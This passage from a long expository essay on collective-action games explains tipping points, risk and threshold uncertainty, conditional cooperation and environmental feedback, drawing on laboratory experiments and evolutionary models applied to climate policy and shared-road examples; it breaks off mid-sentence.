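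With random switches, the population never settles permanently, so Santos and Pacheco calculated the stationary distribution, the share of time the population spends at each number of cooperators over a very long run. With N = 6, M = 3, c = 0.1 and a high risk, the population spent most of its time in states where cooperators prevailed, whatever state it started from. They call the tipping point "irrelevant" in such a population because chance carries the population past it.

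In a population of 50, a tipping point of 0.20 is about 10 cooperators, and one of 0.12 is about six. Near universal defection, a cooperator earns 0.1 less than a defector. At the noise level that Santos and Pacheco chose, a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator still copies the cooperator 38% of the time, while a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches 62% of the time. Imitation therefore favors defection, but not strongly, and random switches keep adding new cooperators.

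I don't think this applies to large populations. In a population of 5,000, the same tipping point is nearly 1,000 cooperators, and random errors mostly cancel out, so the population would almost never cross it by accident.

The stationary distribution also averages over unlimited time, so it does not measure how long a population that starts at universal defection takes to leave that state for the first time.

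Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) got the same result in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* with random switches half as frequent. They also found that the risk has to be higher for cooperation to appear when the group is a larger share of the population. A world summit is the extreme case because the group is the entire population.

### What people do

The best-known test on people is an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Thirty groups of six students played for ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account each round. If a group collected €120, its members kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Most of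 the 90% groups that failed came close. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012) points out that a narrow miss is the worst result, because the players pay almost the full price and still risk losing the rest of their money.

Theory predicts a tipping point in a simplified version of this game, where each player pays either the fair share of €20 or nothing, so the group succeeds only if all six pay. The fair share is half the endowment, so the calculation must account for contributors having less left to lose. At 90% risk, a contributor keeps €20 if the group succeeds and expects to keep €2 if it fails, while a defector expects to keep €4. Contributing is better if the chance that all five others pay is above one in nine. With randomly formed groups, that requires more than about 64% of the population to be cooperators.

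At 50% risk a defector expects €20, as much as a contributor keeps when everyone pays, so contributing never does better than defecting. At 10% a defector expects €36, and the whole group does better on average by not contributing. The failure of all ten groups at 10% therefore isn't a failure of collective action.

Two newer experiments used similar stakes, but players were certain to lose 90% of whatever they had left if their group missed the target, which on average equals a 90% chance of losing everything. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used groups of six with a target of half their money. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same researchers, reports a later experiment with 750 people in groups of five, which compared targets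 of half and three quarters of the group's money. The table applies the same pay-all-or-nothing simplification to both experiments.

| Experiment, target known | Fair share | Tipping point in the simplified game | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90% risk | 20 of 40 | 64% | 5 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, six players | 20 of 40 | 64% | 9 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, five players, low target | 20 of 40 | 58% | 25 of 25 |
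| Hurlstone and colleagues, five players, high target | 30 of 40 | 76% | 16 of 25 |

In the larger experiment, more groups failed when the tipping point was higher, as the theory predicts. The first two rows have the same tipping point but quite different results. Chance may explain part of this, since each row has only ten groups, but Hurlstone and colleagues also let players announce a group target and a personal pledge before rounds 1 and 6. The pledges were not binding, but they could change what each player expected of the others, and so where the group started.

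Group size matters for real players too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), larger groups reached the target less often. Groups of every size did better when they could communicate, mainly because cooperative players kept investing when their group had fallen behind.

Cooperation can also last much longer than ten rounds. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (2024) describes two experiments in Spain, in 2018 and 2020, in which people played one round a day for 28 days. Each person received 100 points a day, and a group of six had to spend 300, a fair share of 50 each, to avert the loss. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) analyses the 2018 data, in which average contributions were close to 51 at a 90% risk and just over 48 at 60%. The gap is small, but only the higher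 average is enough to meet a group's target. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began between the two experiments, made no significant difference to the overall average.

### Not knowing where the threshold is

In the games described so far, every player knew the target. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much the group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Not knowing how large the loss would be had little effect on cooperation.

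The reason is again the chance that a contribution is pivotal. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not change the expected loss, but when the threshold is uncertain, no contribution is sure to be decisive, and each reduces the probability of disaster only slightly.

In the follow-up *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated the level of uncertainty at which cooperation would break down and then tested the prediction. Students in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold. The threshold was either exactly 150 or a random number from a range centred on 150.

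Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. One more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and returns another €0.05, so a self-interested player wouldn't buy it. If the range is 145 to 155, the same chip lowers the chance by ten points and is worth €1.55 in total. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and everyone expects the others to cooperate. Buying nothing is an equilibrium whatever the range, so even knowing the threshold exactly adds a second stable outcome without removing the first.

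| Threshold | Range in chips | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The six other groups in the 145–155 treatment still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, while no group at 140–160 or 135–165 avoided it. Pledges also lost their value as players lost the incentive to keep them.

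Pacheco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their evolutionary model by replacing the fixed threshold with a range of possible ones. The damage to cooperation ranged from mild to disastrous, depending on the other conditions. It is less clear whether knowing the odds of each possible threshold matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did better when they knew the odds and others that found no significant effect.

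Better science might reduce uncertainty about the threshold in time for groups to act, and both experiments by Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with a surprise announcement after round 5. In the first experiment, the threshold could initially be anywhere from $0 to $240. Without an announcement, only 30% of groups collected $120, the expected threshold, compared with 90% of groups that knew the threshold. The share was 40% when an announcement narrowed the range to $84–$156 and 70% when it narrowed the range to $108–$132. With ten groups per treatment, even the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant.

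In the second experiment, the announcement also raised the expected threshold from 100 tokens to 150. Contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after the less precise warning and 36% after the more precise one. These rates were no better than the 28% among groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start. Groups had spent five rounds contributing toward the lower target, and they could add at most 100 tokens in the remaining five.

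### What a ten-round game can show about a tipping point

These experiments are good evidence of what makes cooperation easier or harder. Higher risk, a cheaper target and a known threshold all help. The theory also correctly predicted how much uncertainty about the threshold would make cooperation break down. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the tipping point, because x is the share of cooperators in a population whose members meet in many groups and copy whoever does well. In most laboratory games, a player belongs to a single group and never sees how other groups fared.

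The starting point is also wrong for studying escape, because players arrive with no history of failure and usually begin by contributing a fair amount. In the 2025 experiment, groups facing the widest uncertainty contributed $101 on average, although the self-interested equilibrium was about $11. Groups that start this way can show whether cooperation lasts or how it decays, but not how a group escapes universal defection.

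An experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, came closer. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. When the players took over, the groups kept to that pattern, with the rich contributing much less. Groups that could exchange non-binding pledges in rounds 4 and 7 were far more likely to avert the loss, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. Pledges therefore helped groups escape a bad starting point, though not universal defection, since half of each group had been contributing all along.

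Laboratory games also differ from most real dangers in the timing of the loss. They usually place one possible loss at the end, on a date everyone knows. In the model of *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, waiting benefits players only under these conditions. When losses can occur in any round, or at an unknown time, players do better by contributing early. Results from games with a fixed deadline may therefore understate how early people would act if they understood that the loss could come at any time.

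To measure a tipping point directly, an experimenter would have to recruit enough people for many groups, reshuffle the groups every round, and let players see what contributors and non-contributors had earned. They would also have to set the starting share of cooperators, for instance by paying some participants to contribute for the first few rounds and then letting them choose freely. Repeating the experiment with different starting shares would show the share above which cooperation grows instead of declining.

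## Checking which game a real problem resembles

Calculating a tipping point requires a payoff for every combination of choices. Real problems don't come with these payoffs listed, so someone has to judge which game the problem resembles, and a wrong judgment can waste all the effort that follows. Suppose a campaigner convinces each of the six households on the gravel road that the other five are about to pay. In the linear game, a household that considers only its own money still won't pay, because its $100 buys it only $50 worth of better road. But suppose the road needs a single $600 load of gravel, worth $300 to each household, and a smaller load would wash away. Then the same news is enough to persuade the household to pay, because its $100 decides whether it gets the $300 benefit.

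Two questions are enough to classify most cases: does the first person to contribute gain by it, and does the last holdout gain by joining everyone else?

| | Last holdout gains by joining | Last holdout gains by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| First contributor loses | Coordination game, or stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| First contributor gains | No dilemma | Chicken |

Universal defection is stable in the top row and unstable in the bottom row. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The volunteer's dilemma is a version of it for groups. A collective-risk game that needs three cooperators out of six has the same two answers as the prisoner's dilemma, but the third contributor gains by joining. It therefore also helps to ask whether a person gains by joining at any level of participation in between.

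### Is the population really at universal defection?

In public goods experiments, cooperation often declines without disappearing. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 linear public goods games with 17,940 participants. Players contributed 49% of their endowment on average at first, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At that rate, contributions would take about 20 rounds to reach zero. *The stability of conditional cooperation* reports the same pattern and adds that cooperation "rarely disappears altogether".

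If 20% of a real population contributes, that share may have settled at a cooperative equilibrium or may be falling toward zero. It takes several measurements over time to tell which.

Climate action is also somewhere in between. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies and found that 148 started from a neutral point, with no existing level of cooperation. Real people and governments start from a level they know is too low, which probably affects what they expect of each other.

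### Why contributions decline

There are two main explanations for the decline. One is that most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and cut back when others give less than expected. The other is that many players misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), Fischbacher and Gächter tested the first explanation on 140 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The tables could determine real payments, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. By this measure, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders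 who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no pattern.

Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others. Averaged over all the students, the tables come to a simple rule:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

If the others give 8 tokens, about the first-round average, a player following this rule gives 4.4. If everyone follows it, the average falls to 2.8 in the next round and 2.1 in the one after that, and eventually settles at about 1.7 tokens, or 8% of the endowment.

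The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Their contributions fell more slowly than the rule implies, because they revised their expectations only partway toward what they had just seen others contribute. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players using the students' tables and this gradual revision, and the simulated contributions closely followed the real ones. Simulated players who matched their expectations exactly kept contributing at about the starting level. Free riders therefore speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it.

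This rule has no tipping point. If a campaign convinced everyone that the others would give all 20 tokens, the average contribution would be 9.5 tokens in the next round, then 5.0, then 3.1. A tipping point would require people to give more than the others once contributions passed a certain level, but these students on average gave less.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested the second explanation by changing what players saw between rounds. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and payoffs.

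| What players saw after each round | Groups | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | −1.0 |
| What the others contributed | 53 | −1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | −3.6 |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 |

Contributions fell almost twice as fast when players were shown their earnings as well as the others' contributions. Seeing their earnings should make no difference to players who understand the game, because they can work them out from the contributions. There were other signs of confusion. Before the main game, 82% of participants contributed in a round with computer partners, although this helped nobody and cost them money. At the end, only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. 54% said they had tried to make as much money as possible, and 28% said they had tried to avoid unequal outcomes.

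Burton-Chellew and West found that learning also explains why contributions fall faster in some games than in others. In a large group, or when each token returns a lot, the others' contributions change a player's earnings so much that the cost of the player's own contribution is hard to notice. In one experiment, players put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In groups of three, with a return of 0.4 per token, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In groups of twelve, or with a return of 0.8, they ended at just over 50%. Across the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster with smaller groups and lower returns.

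There is also evidence against the confusion explanation. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which contributions recovered after the game restarted. Players who had simply learned to free ride would have kept free riding. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reports that simple learning can't produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained their participants more thoroughly and found that they gave significantly more when playing with people than with computers.

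Two replies to Wang and colleagues appeared within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the participants in the second experiment still failed a question about how to maximise earnings after passing the training quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that there was no comparison group with ordinary training, and that the participants still gave substantial amounts to computers.

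Both explanations are probably partly right. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, but only 21 groups were shown nothing, and the confidence interval includes effects of up to about 2.2 percentage points per round. Showing players only their earnings sped up the decline by an estimated 2.6 points compared with showing them nothing, so the two effects may be similar in size.

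In a real problem, it matters whether people already know what contributing costs them. A household that has paid into a road fund for ten years knows this, so confusion is unlikely to explain why it pays or stops paying. In a new scheme, early enthusiasm may come partly from misunderstanding, and it could fade even if nobody free rides.

### The dispute over the climate game

Scholars have described climate policy as three of the four games in the first table. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by not cutting emissions whatever the others do, so cooperation needs penalties or some other change in payoffs. If it is a coordination game, countries would rather cut emissions if the others did but don't trust them to, and credible assurances could be enough. If it is chicken, each country wants the others to cut emissions but would act alone to avoid the worst outcome.

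*The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, June 2026) tests which game best fits global carbon dioxide emissions. It models the world as two blocs that learn from their payoffs and emit in proportion to how much they defect. The game is defined by "greed", which is what a bloc gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and "fear", which is what it loses by cooperating when the other defects. Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, only fear in the stag hunt and only greed in chicken. The paper fits each game to emissions from 1850 to 2022, with either identical blocs or blocs that could differ, and gives higher scores to fits that predict better.

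| Game | Identical blocs | Different blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 151.7 | 158.5 |
| Chicken | 151.7 | 199.2 or 159.3 (two solutions) |
| Stag hunt | −45.4 | 76.6 |
| No dilemma | −268.1 | −268.5 |

Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that the climate problem is more likely to be free riding than a failure of coordination. In their best prisoner's dilemma model, a bloc with 79% of emissions defects mainly out of greed and a smaller bloc mainly out of fear. They would therefore first use cheaper clean energy and charges on imports from countries that don't cut emissions to reduce what the larger bloc gains by defecting, and then support the smaller bloc with transfers.

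The stag hunt's poor score is weaker evidence against it than it looks. The model equates emissions with defection, so it treats the low emissions of 1850 as almost complete cooperation. In the best model, the two blocs start by defecting 0.2% and 1.6% of the time. Near-universal cooperation is stable in a stag hunt, so defection has little chance to grow from there, and almost any series that rises from close to zero would count against coordination. But people in 1850 emitted little because they had few machines that burned coal, so their low emissions are not evidence of whether governments today would cut emissions if they trusted each other.

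The fit also doesn't show whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, which is what someone trying to end universal defection most needs to know. The games differ only in whether a lone cooperator does worse than if it had defected, and so in whether universal defection is stable. Both models get the same score when the blocs are identical. Banihashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable when the blocs differ, because the chicken scores rely on narrower starting assumptions. A 20% change in the large emitter's fear in the prisoner's dilemma model changed projected emissions by only 1%, so emissions data contain little information about fear.

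A country may face both a coordination problem and a temptation to free ride. *Heterogeneity and global climate action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) presents a model in which each country's decision to act depends on current emissions, how many other countries are acting, and its own circumstances, such as income, vulnerability to damage and fossil fuel revenue. Peer pressure draws countries in as others act, while falling emissions tempt them to leave the work to others. Galanis and colleagues estimated the model from records of climate laws and ran it forward to 2050. Participation levelled off while the stock of emissions kept rising. All countries acted, and emissions fell to net zero, only if peer pressure was strong and countries differed little in their willingness to act.

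In the other runs, reluctant countries that had joined under pressure dropped out once emissions began to fall. Each departure immediately reduced the pressure on the rest, but emissions responded only later, so more countries left before the danger could bring them back. One weakness of the estimates is that they count laws as action. Passing a law costs much less than closing coal plants, so countries may copy each other's laws more readily than each other's emissions cuts.

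Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued against both readings in 2020. According to Banihashemi and colleagues, the pair called free riding "empirically unsubstantiated" in important cases and argued that governments base climate policy on domestic conflicts over who pays, with little regard to what other countries do. If so, a country might fail to act even when acting would benefit it as a whole, because the people who would lose are better organised than those who would gain.

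Banihashemi and colleagues reply that the two views are compatible, since free-riding incentives may work through domestic conflict in practice, and the total outcome still looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But this doesn't help much in choosing an intervention, because if domestic groups that would lose from a policy are blocking it, lowering the country's average cost may not end their opposition.

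In a linear game or a prisoner's dilemma, the best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. So when a self-interested government ignores other countries' climate policies, its behavior fits the free-riding account as well as the domestic-conflict account. Better evidence would come from cases where only domestic or only international conditions change. If a country adopts a carbon tax after compensating its coal regions, while nothing changes abroad, domestic conflict was probably the obstacle. If it adopts the tax only after a trading partner puts a charge on its exports, the international payoffs mattered.

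Some climate actions aren't collective action problems. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2024), in *Encouraging Cooperation in Climate Collective Action Problems*, give the examples of insulating a home, walking or cycling, and eating more plants, which can save money or improve health whatever anyone else does. People may still hold back because they don't know about the benefits or doubt they will get them. A loan or better information could help, while an appeal to do one's share would address the wrong problem.

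### What people think others will do

If most people are conditional cooperators, a population could be stuck at a low level of cooperation partly because people underestimate each other's willingness to cooperate. In their review of games, Martin and colleagues note that people generally see climate change as a serious threat, and cite a 2024 study by Andre and others as evidence that people significantly underestimate others' support for climate action. Telling people how much support there is would then be an easy way to raise contributions.

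People make the opposite mistake in the laboratory. The students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment overestimated others' contributions in almost every round. The two findings are compatible because expressing support is free and contributing isn't. That difference limits what correcting beliefs can do. People who learn that most of their neighbours support a scheme may start paying, but conditional cooperators will cut back if they see that fewer neighbours pay than said they would. A campaign would do better to publicise actual payments, provided they are higher than people expect.

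Real contributions are also hard to predict from games. Martin and colleagues found two studies that compared how much people cooperated in a game with how much they gave to carbon credits in a separate task. Both suggest that cooperation in the game may be a poor guide to giving.

### When people can protect themselves

In the games so far, a player can either contribute or free ride. In many real problems, a player can instead pay for protection that covers only itself. A city can build a flood wall, and a rich household can hire private firefighters.

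Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, tested this option with 7,504 students. Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units of money and two poor players with 80. In each of ten rounds, a player could spend up to 20 units on a private solution, which cost 60 and protected only the buyer, or on a public solution, which cost 160 and protected the whole group. At the end, anyone without protection lost all their remaining money. A group that paid only for the public solution kept 240 units in total, compared with 160 if all four players bought only private protection.

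Private protection tempts the rich more than the poor, even if both are equally public-spirited. A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each player must choose at the start, and the public solution needs 40 from each player. A rich player keeps 80 if the public solution succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 60 for certain with private protection. Contributing is the better bet only if the player is more than 75% sure that the other three will pay. A poor player keeps 40 if the public solution succeeds and 20 with private protection, so the threshold is only 50%.

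| | Rich players | Poor players |
|---|---|---|
| Bought private protection | 62.1% | 32.0% |
| Share of wealth they gave to the public solution | 31.3% | 39.8% |
| Share that participants had called fair beforehand | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| Ended with no protection | 6.4% | 15.7% |

Rich players bought private protection more often than poor players in all 34 countries. It made no difference whether players had become rich by luck or by doing better on a task. The average group ended with 86 units, far less than it would have had if everyone had bought private protection. About 61% of groups paid for the public solution, but in 80% of those groups at least one member had also bought a private one.

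Inequality also rose, with the Gini coefficient going from 0.10 to 0.71. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has almost everything.

Two factors were associated with success almost everywhere. The odds of reaching the public solution were 11% higher for each extra unit a group contributed in the first round, and 56% higher for each additional conditional cooperator in the group. The first result is partly arithmetic, because early contributions count toward the 160 units the group needs. Malthouse and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory, so the results are better evidence of what successful groups look like than of what makes a group succeed.

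Private protection makes it harder to get a population that contributes nothing to start contributing to a public solution. It limits what people lose if the group fails, which raises the tipping point, as a lower risk does in the collective-risk game. People are also more comfortable than under universal defection in the ordinary game, since everyone who can afford protection has some. Malthouse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups were often willing to abolish private solutions, and doing so increased support for the public one. Abolishing private protection is less suited to climate change, because some damage will come whatever countries do and people will need flood walls.

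### Observations that tell the games apart

The most direct evidence is how much one more contribution benefits the person who makes it at different levels of participation. For the gravel roads, this means comparing similar roads where one, three or five households already pay, rather than comparing payers with free riders on the same road.

| What one more $100 payment returns to the payer | Closest game | Is universal defection stable? |
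|---|---|---|
| The same amount, below $100, however many others pay | Linear game | Yes, with no tipping point |
| Little when few or nearly all others pay, over $100 in between | Collective-risk game | Yes, with a tipping point if the gain in between is large enough |
| Under $100 when few others pay, over $100 when most do | Coordination game | Yes, with a tipping point |
| Over $100 when nobody else pays, under $100 when most do | Chicken | No |
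| Over $100 however many others pay | No dilemma | No |

When nobody can measure returns, behaviour gives weaker clues. If people contribute more when others do, they may be in a coordination game, or they may be conditional cooperators in a linear one. A temporary push to raise participation can help distinguish the two. In a coordination game, participation holds or grows afterwards if the push took it past the tipping point. Among conditional cooperators who only partly match each other, it falls back however high the push raised it, as it did in Zurich. If people contribute less when others contribute more, the problem looks more like chicken, or like a collective-risk game in which the group already has enough cooperators.

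In the last row of the table, it is unclear why anyone still refuses to contribute. The people who decide may not be the ones who gain, as Aklin and Mildenberger argue about governments, or they may lack the cash or not know what they would save. What non-contributors spend on protecting themselves is also worth checking, since a household that has bought a truck with heavy suspension has less reason to care whether anyone fixes the road.

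## Relying on feedback from the environment

If nobody repairs the gravel road, it gets worse every winter. Eventually the worst pothole may start breaking axles, and a household that drives through it every day could gain by spending $100 to fill it, whatever the neighbours do. Universal defection would then end without a campaign, a fine or an agreement. But if the winter washes out a culvert that costs $300 to replace, a household with $100 to spend can't repair it alone, even though the damage is worse than any pothole.

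Both are cases of environmental feedback, in which behaviour changes the state of a shared resource, and that state changes the payoffs of cooperating and defecting. Many people expect climate policy to work like the pothole, with worsening damage eventually pushing everyone to act. The models support this only if a worse environment makes contributing the better choice even when no one else contributes.

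### When contributing pays in a depleted environment

Joshua Weitz and colleagues published an influential model of this feedback in 2016. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) sets out its equations. Players meet in pairs. The state of the environment, n, runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full), and the payoffs are a weighted average of those in a depleted and a full environment. The table shows how much more a player earns by cooperating than by defecting. The numbers for a full environment are from Lin and Weitz, and those for a depleted one are illustrative.

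| | Full environment | Depleted environment |
|---|---|---|
| The other player cooperates | −2 | +3 |
| The other player defects | −1 | +1 |

In a full environment this is a prisoner's dilemma. In a depleted one, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With a share x of cooperators, the average advantage of cooperating is

f_C − f_D = (1 − n)(1 + 2x) − n(1 + x)

and two equations describe how behaviour and the environment change together:

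- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)
- dn/dt = n(1 − n)[2x − (1 − x)]

The first is the usual replicator equation. In the second, cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it, and the 2 means that a cooperator restores it twice as fast as a defector degrades it. The environment therefore improves when more than a third of the population cooperates. Starting from a full environment and many cooperators, the population goes through four stages:

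1. Defectors earn more than cooperators, so the share of cooperators falls.
2. When it drops below a third, the environment starts to deteriorate.
3. When n drops below 0.5, a lone cooperator among defectors earns more than they do, and cooperation spreads again.
4. When cooperators exceed a third, the environment recovers. Once n is above 0.6, defecting pays again even if everyone else cooperates, and the cycle restarts.

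In the model by Weitz and colleagues, universal defection isn't stable because it ruins the environment, and a ruined environment favours cooperators. Universal cooperation isn't stable either, and the population swings between the two. They called this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

The escape depends on the +1 in the bottom right of the table, which is the gain to a lone cooperator when the resource is depleted and everyone else defects. If this number were −1, universal defection in a depleted environment would be stable, even if the +3 above it stayed the same. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, note that most versions of the 2016 model end with a depleted resource.

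A model can also build the escape from universal defection into its assumptions. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, swap the payoffs of cooperators and defectors when the environment is fully degraded. In their prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is then unstable and half the population ends up cooperating, whatever the exact payoffs. They chose a complete swap because it adds no new parameters, so the result is not evidence about whether degradation reverses incentives in any real setting. In games where a lone cooperator would normally gain, the same swap makes universal defection stable.

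Yeast is a real example of scarcity favouring cooperators. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility*, describe experiments on cells that prefer glucose but can live on table sugar if they make an enzyme to break it down. Making the enzyme takes energy from the cell, but the whole population can use the sugar it releases. When experimenters add glucose, cells that don't make the enzyme spread and can drive the others extinct.

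Scarcity doesn't always give people a reason to contribute. A fishing crew that holds back when few fish remain mostly leaves them for other crews, so depletion may not give it a reason to fish less. Relying on this kind of feedback would require evidence that a person acting alone gains more by contributing as the resource declines.

### Why the cycle may stop

A depleted environment can help cooperation recover only if some cooperators are left. Suppose 1% of the population cooperates and n is 0.99. If behaviour and the environment change at the same basic speed, cooperators in the example fall to about 0.04% before n reaches 0.5 and contributing becomes the better strategy. If behaviour changes twice as fast, as in Lin and Weitz's simulations, they fall to about 0.0016%, or less than one person in a population of 10,000.

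Lin and Weitz simulated 10,000 individuals and found that the swings ended when chance eliminated one strategy. If cooperators disappear, the environment stays depleted, because individuals who only imitate others can't adopt a strategy that nobody uses.

Gong and colleagues proved that if players occasionally switch strategy at random, without comparing payoffs, the population can settle into a lasting cycle from almost any starting point. If these random switches aren't too rare, the cycle stays well away from both extremes, so the resource never comes close to collapse. A real population in this situation would benefit from keeping a few contributors through the good years, when contributors do worse than defectors.

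In the 2016 model, behaviour pushes the environment toward one of two extremes, and how quickly the environment changes doesn't affect whether the oscillations persist. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) generalises the approach to environments that also change on their own, such as a fish stock that regrows. The outcome then depends critically on how fast the environment changes relative to behaviour. One likely reason is that a resource that recovers quickly makes up for overuse before many people have changed their strategy, while the state of a slow one still reflects what people did long ago.

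Location also changes the result. Lin and Weitz placed their 10,000 individuals on a grid where each played only with neighbours. Cooperation could survive in some cases where it died out in a well-mixed population, including some where a lone cooperator loses even in a depleted environment but cooperators do well together. A cluster of cooperators mostly meets other cooperators, and when the resource stays local, the cluster also keeps more of what it restores. When the resource spread instantly across the grid, one large cluster of cooperators grew and shrank in ever larger swings until cooperation collapsed. The atmosphere resembles this case more than a village forest does.

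In Chen and Perc's simulations, which also used a grid, cooperators survived when the shared resource was scarce at first and died out when it was too abundant, because defectors could live off the surplus long enough to outlast them. Half the players started as cooperators, so the simulations are better evidence that scarcity can protect cooperation than that it can start it. Chen and Perc also warn that the result may not hold in a well-mixed population.

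### When the danger grows with defection

In a collective-risk game, the environment's response to defection is a rising risk of disaster. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, replaced the fixed risk r with one that follows the equation

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x]

Defectors raise the risk and cooperators lower it, and u is the strength of the defectors' effect relative to the cooperators'. The risk stops changing when the share of cooperators is u/(1 + u). The table uses groups of six that need three cooperators, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, as in the earlier example with a fixed risk.

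| u | Share of cooperators at which risk is steady | Stable state other than universal defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | none |
| 2 | 67% | 67% cooperators, risk 0.61 |
| 4 | 80% | 74% cooperators, risk 1 |

Universal defection with a risk of 1 is stable in every row. In the first row it is the only stable state, although a population with 74% cooperators would remain there if the risk were fixed at 1. With feedback, their success lowers the risk, the benefit of contributing falls, and people stop contributing. The risk doesn't start to rise again until fewer than a third of the population cooperates, which is too late for contributions to recover.

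The dividing line is u = (M − 1)/(N − M), or two thirds in this example. It corresponds to 40% cooperators, the share at which a player is most likely to be pivotal. Above that share, extra cooperators make each contribution less likely to be pivotal, which keeps the population near its resting point. Below it, extra cooperators make contributing more attractive, so small deviations grow. When u equals the dividing value, Liu and colleagues found a lasting cycle in cooperation and risk, which the population reaches only if it starts with enough cooperators. They found the same pattern when the risk rose or fell sharply around a threshold share of cooperators.

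### When cooperation, risk and cost move together

The cost of contributing can also depend on what others do. A country that cuts emissions while few others do may pay more for clean technology than one that joins a large effort. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* adds this to the rising risk:

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)[C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M) · rb − c]
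- dr/dt = r(1 − r)[μ₁(1 − x) − μ₂x]
- dc/dt = (α − c)(c − β)[θ₁(1 − x) − θ₂x + θ₃r − θ₄(1 − r)]

The first equation is the earlier collective-risk game, except that r and c now change. In the second, the risk rises when people defect and falls when they cooperate. In the third, the cost moves between a minimum β and a maximum α. Defection and high risk raise it, while cooperation and low risk lower it. All the coefficients are positive.

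The main examples use groups of N = 8 that need M = 5 cooperators, with b = 2 and a cost between 0.1 and 0.3. With μ₁ = 0.9, μ₂ = 0.3, θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5, θ₃ = 0.8 and θ₄ = 0.6, the population has three stable states:

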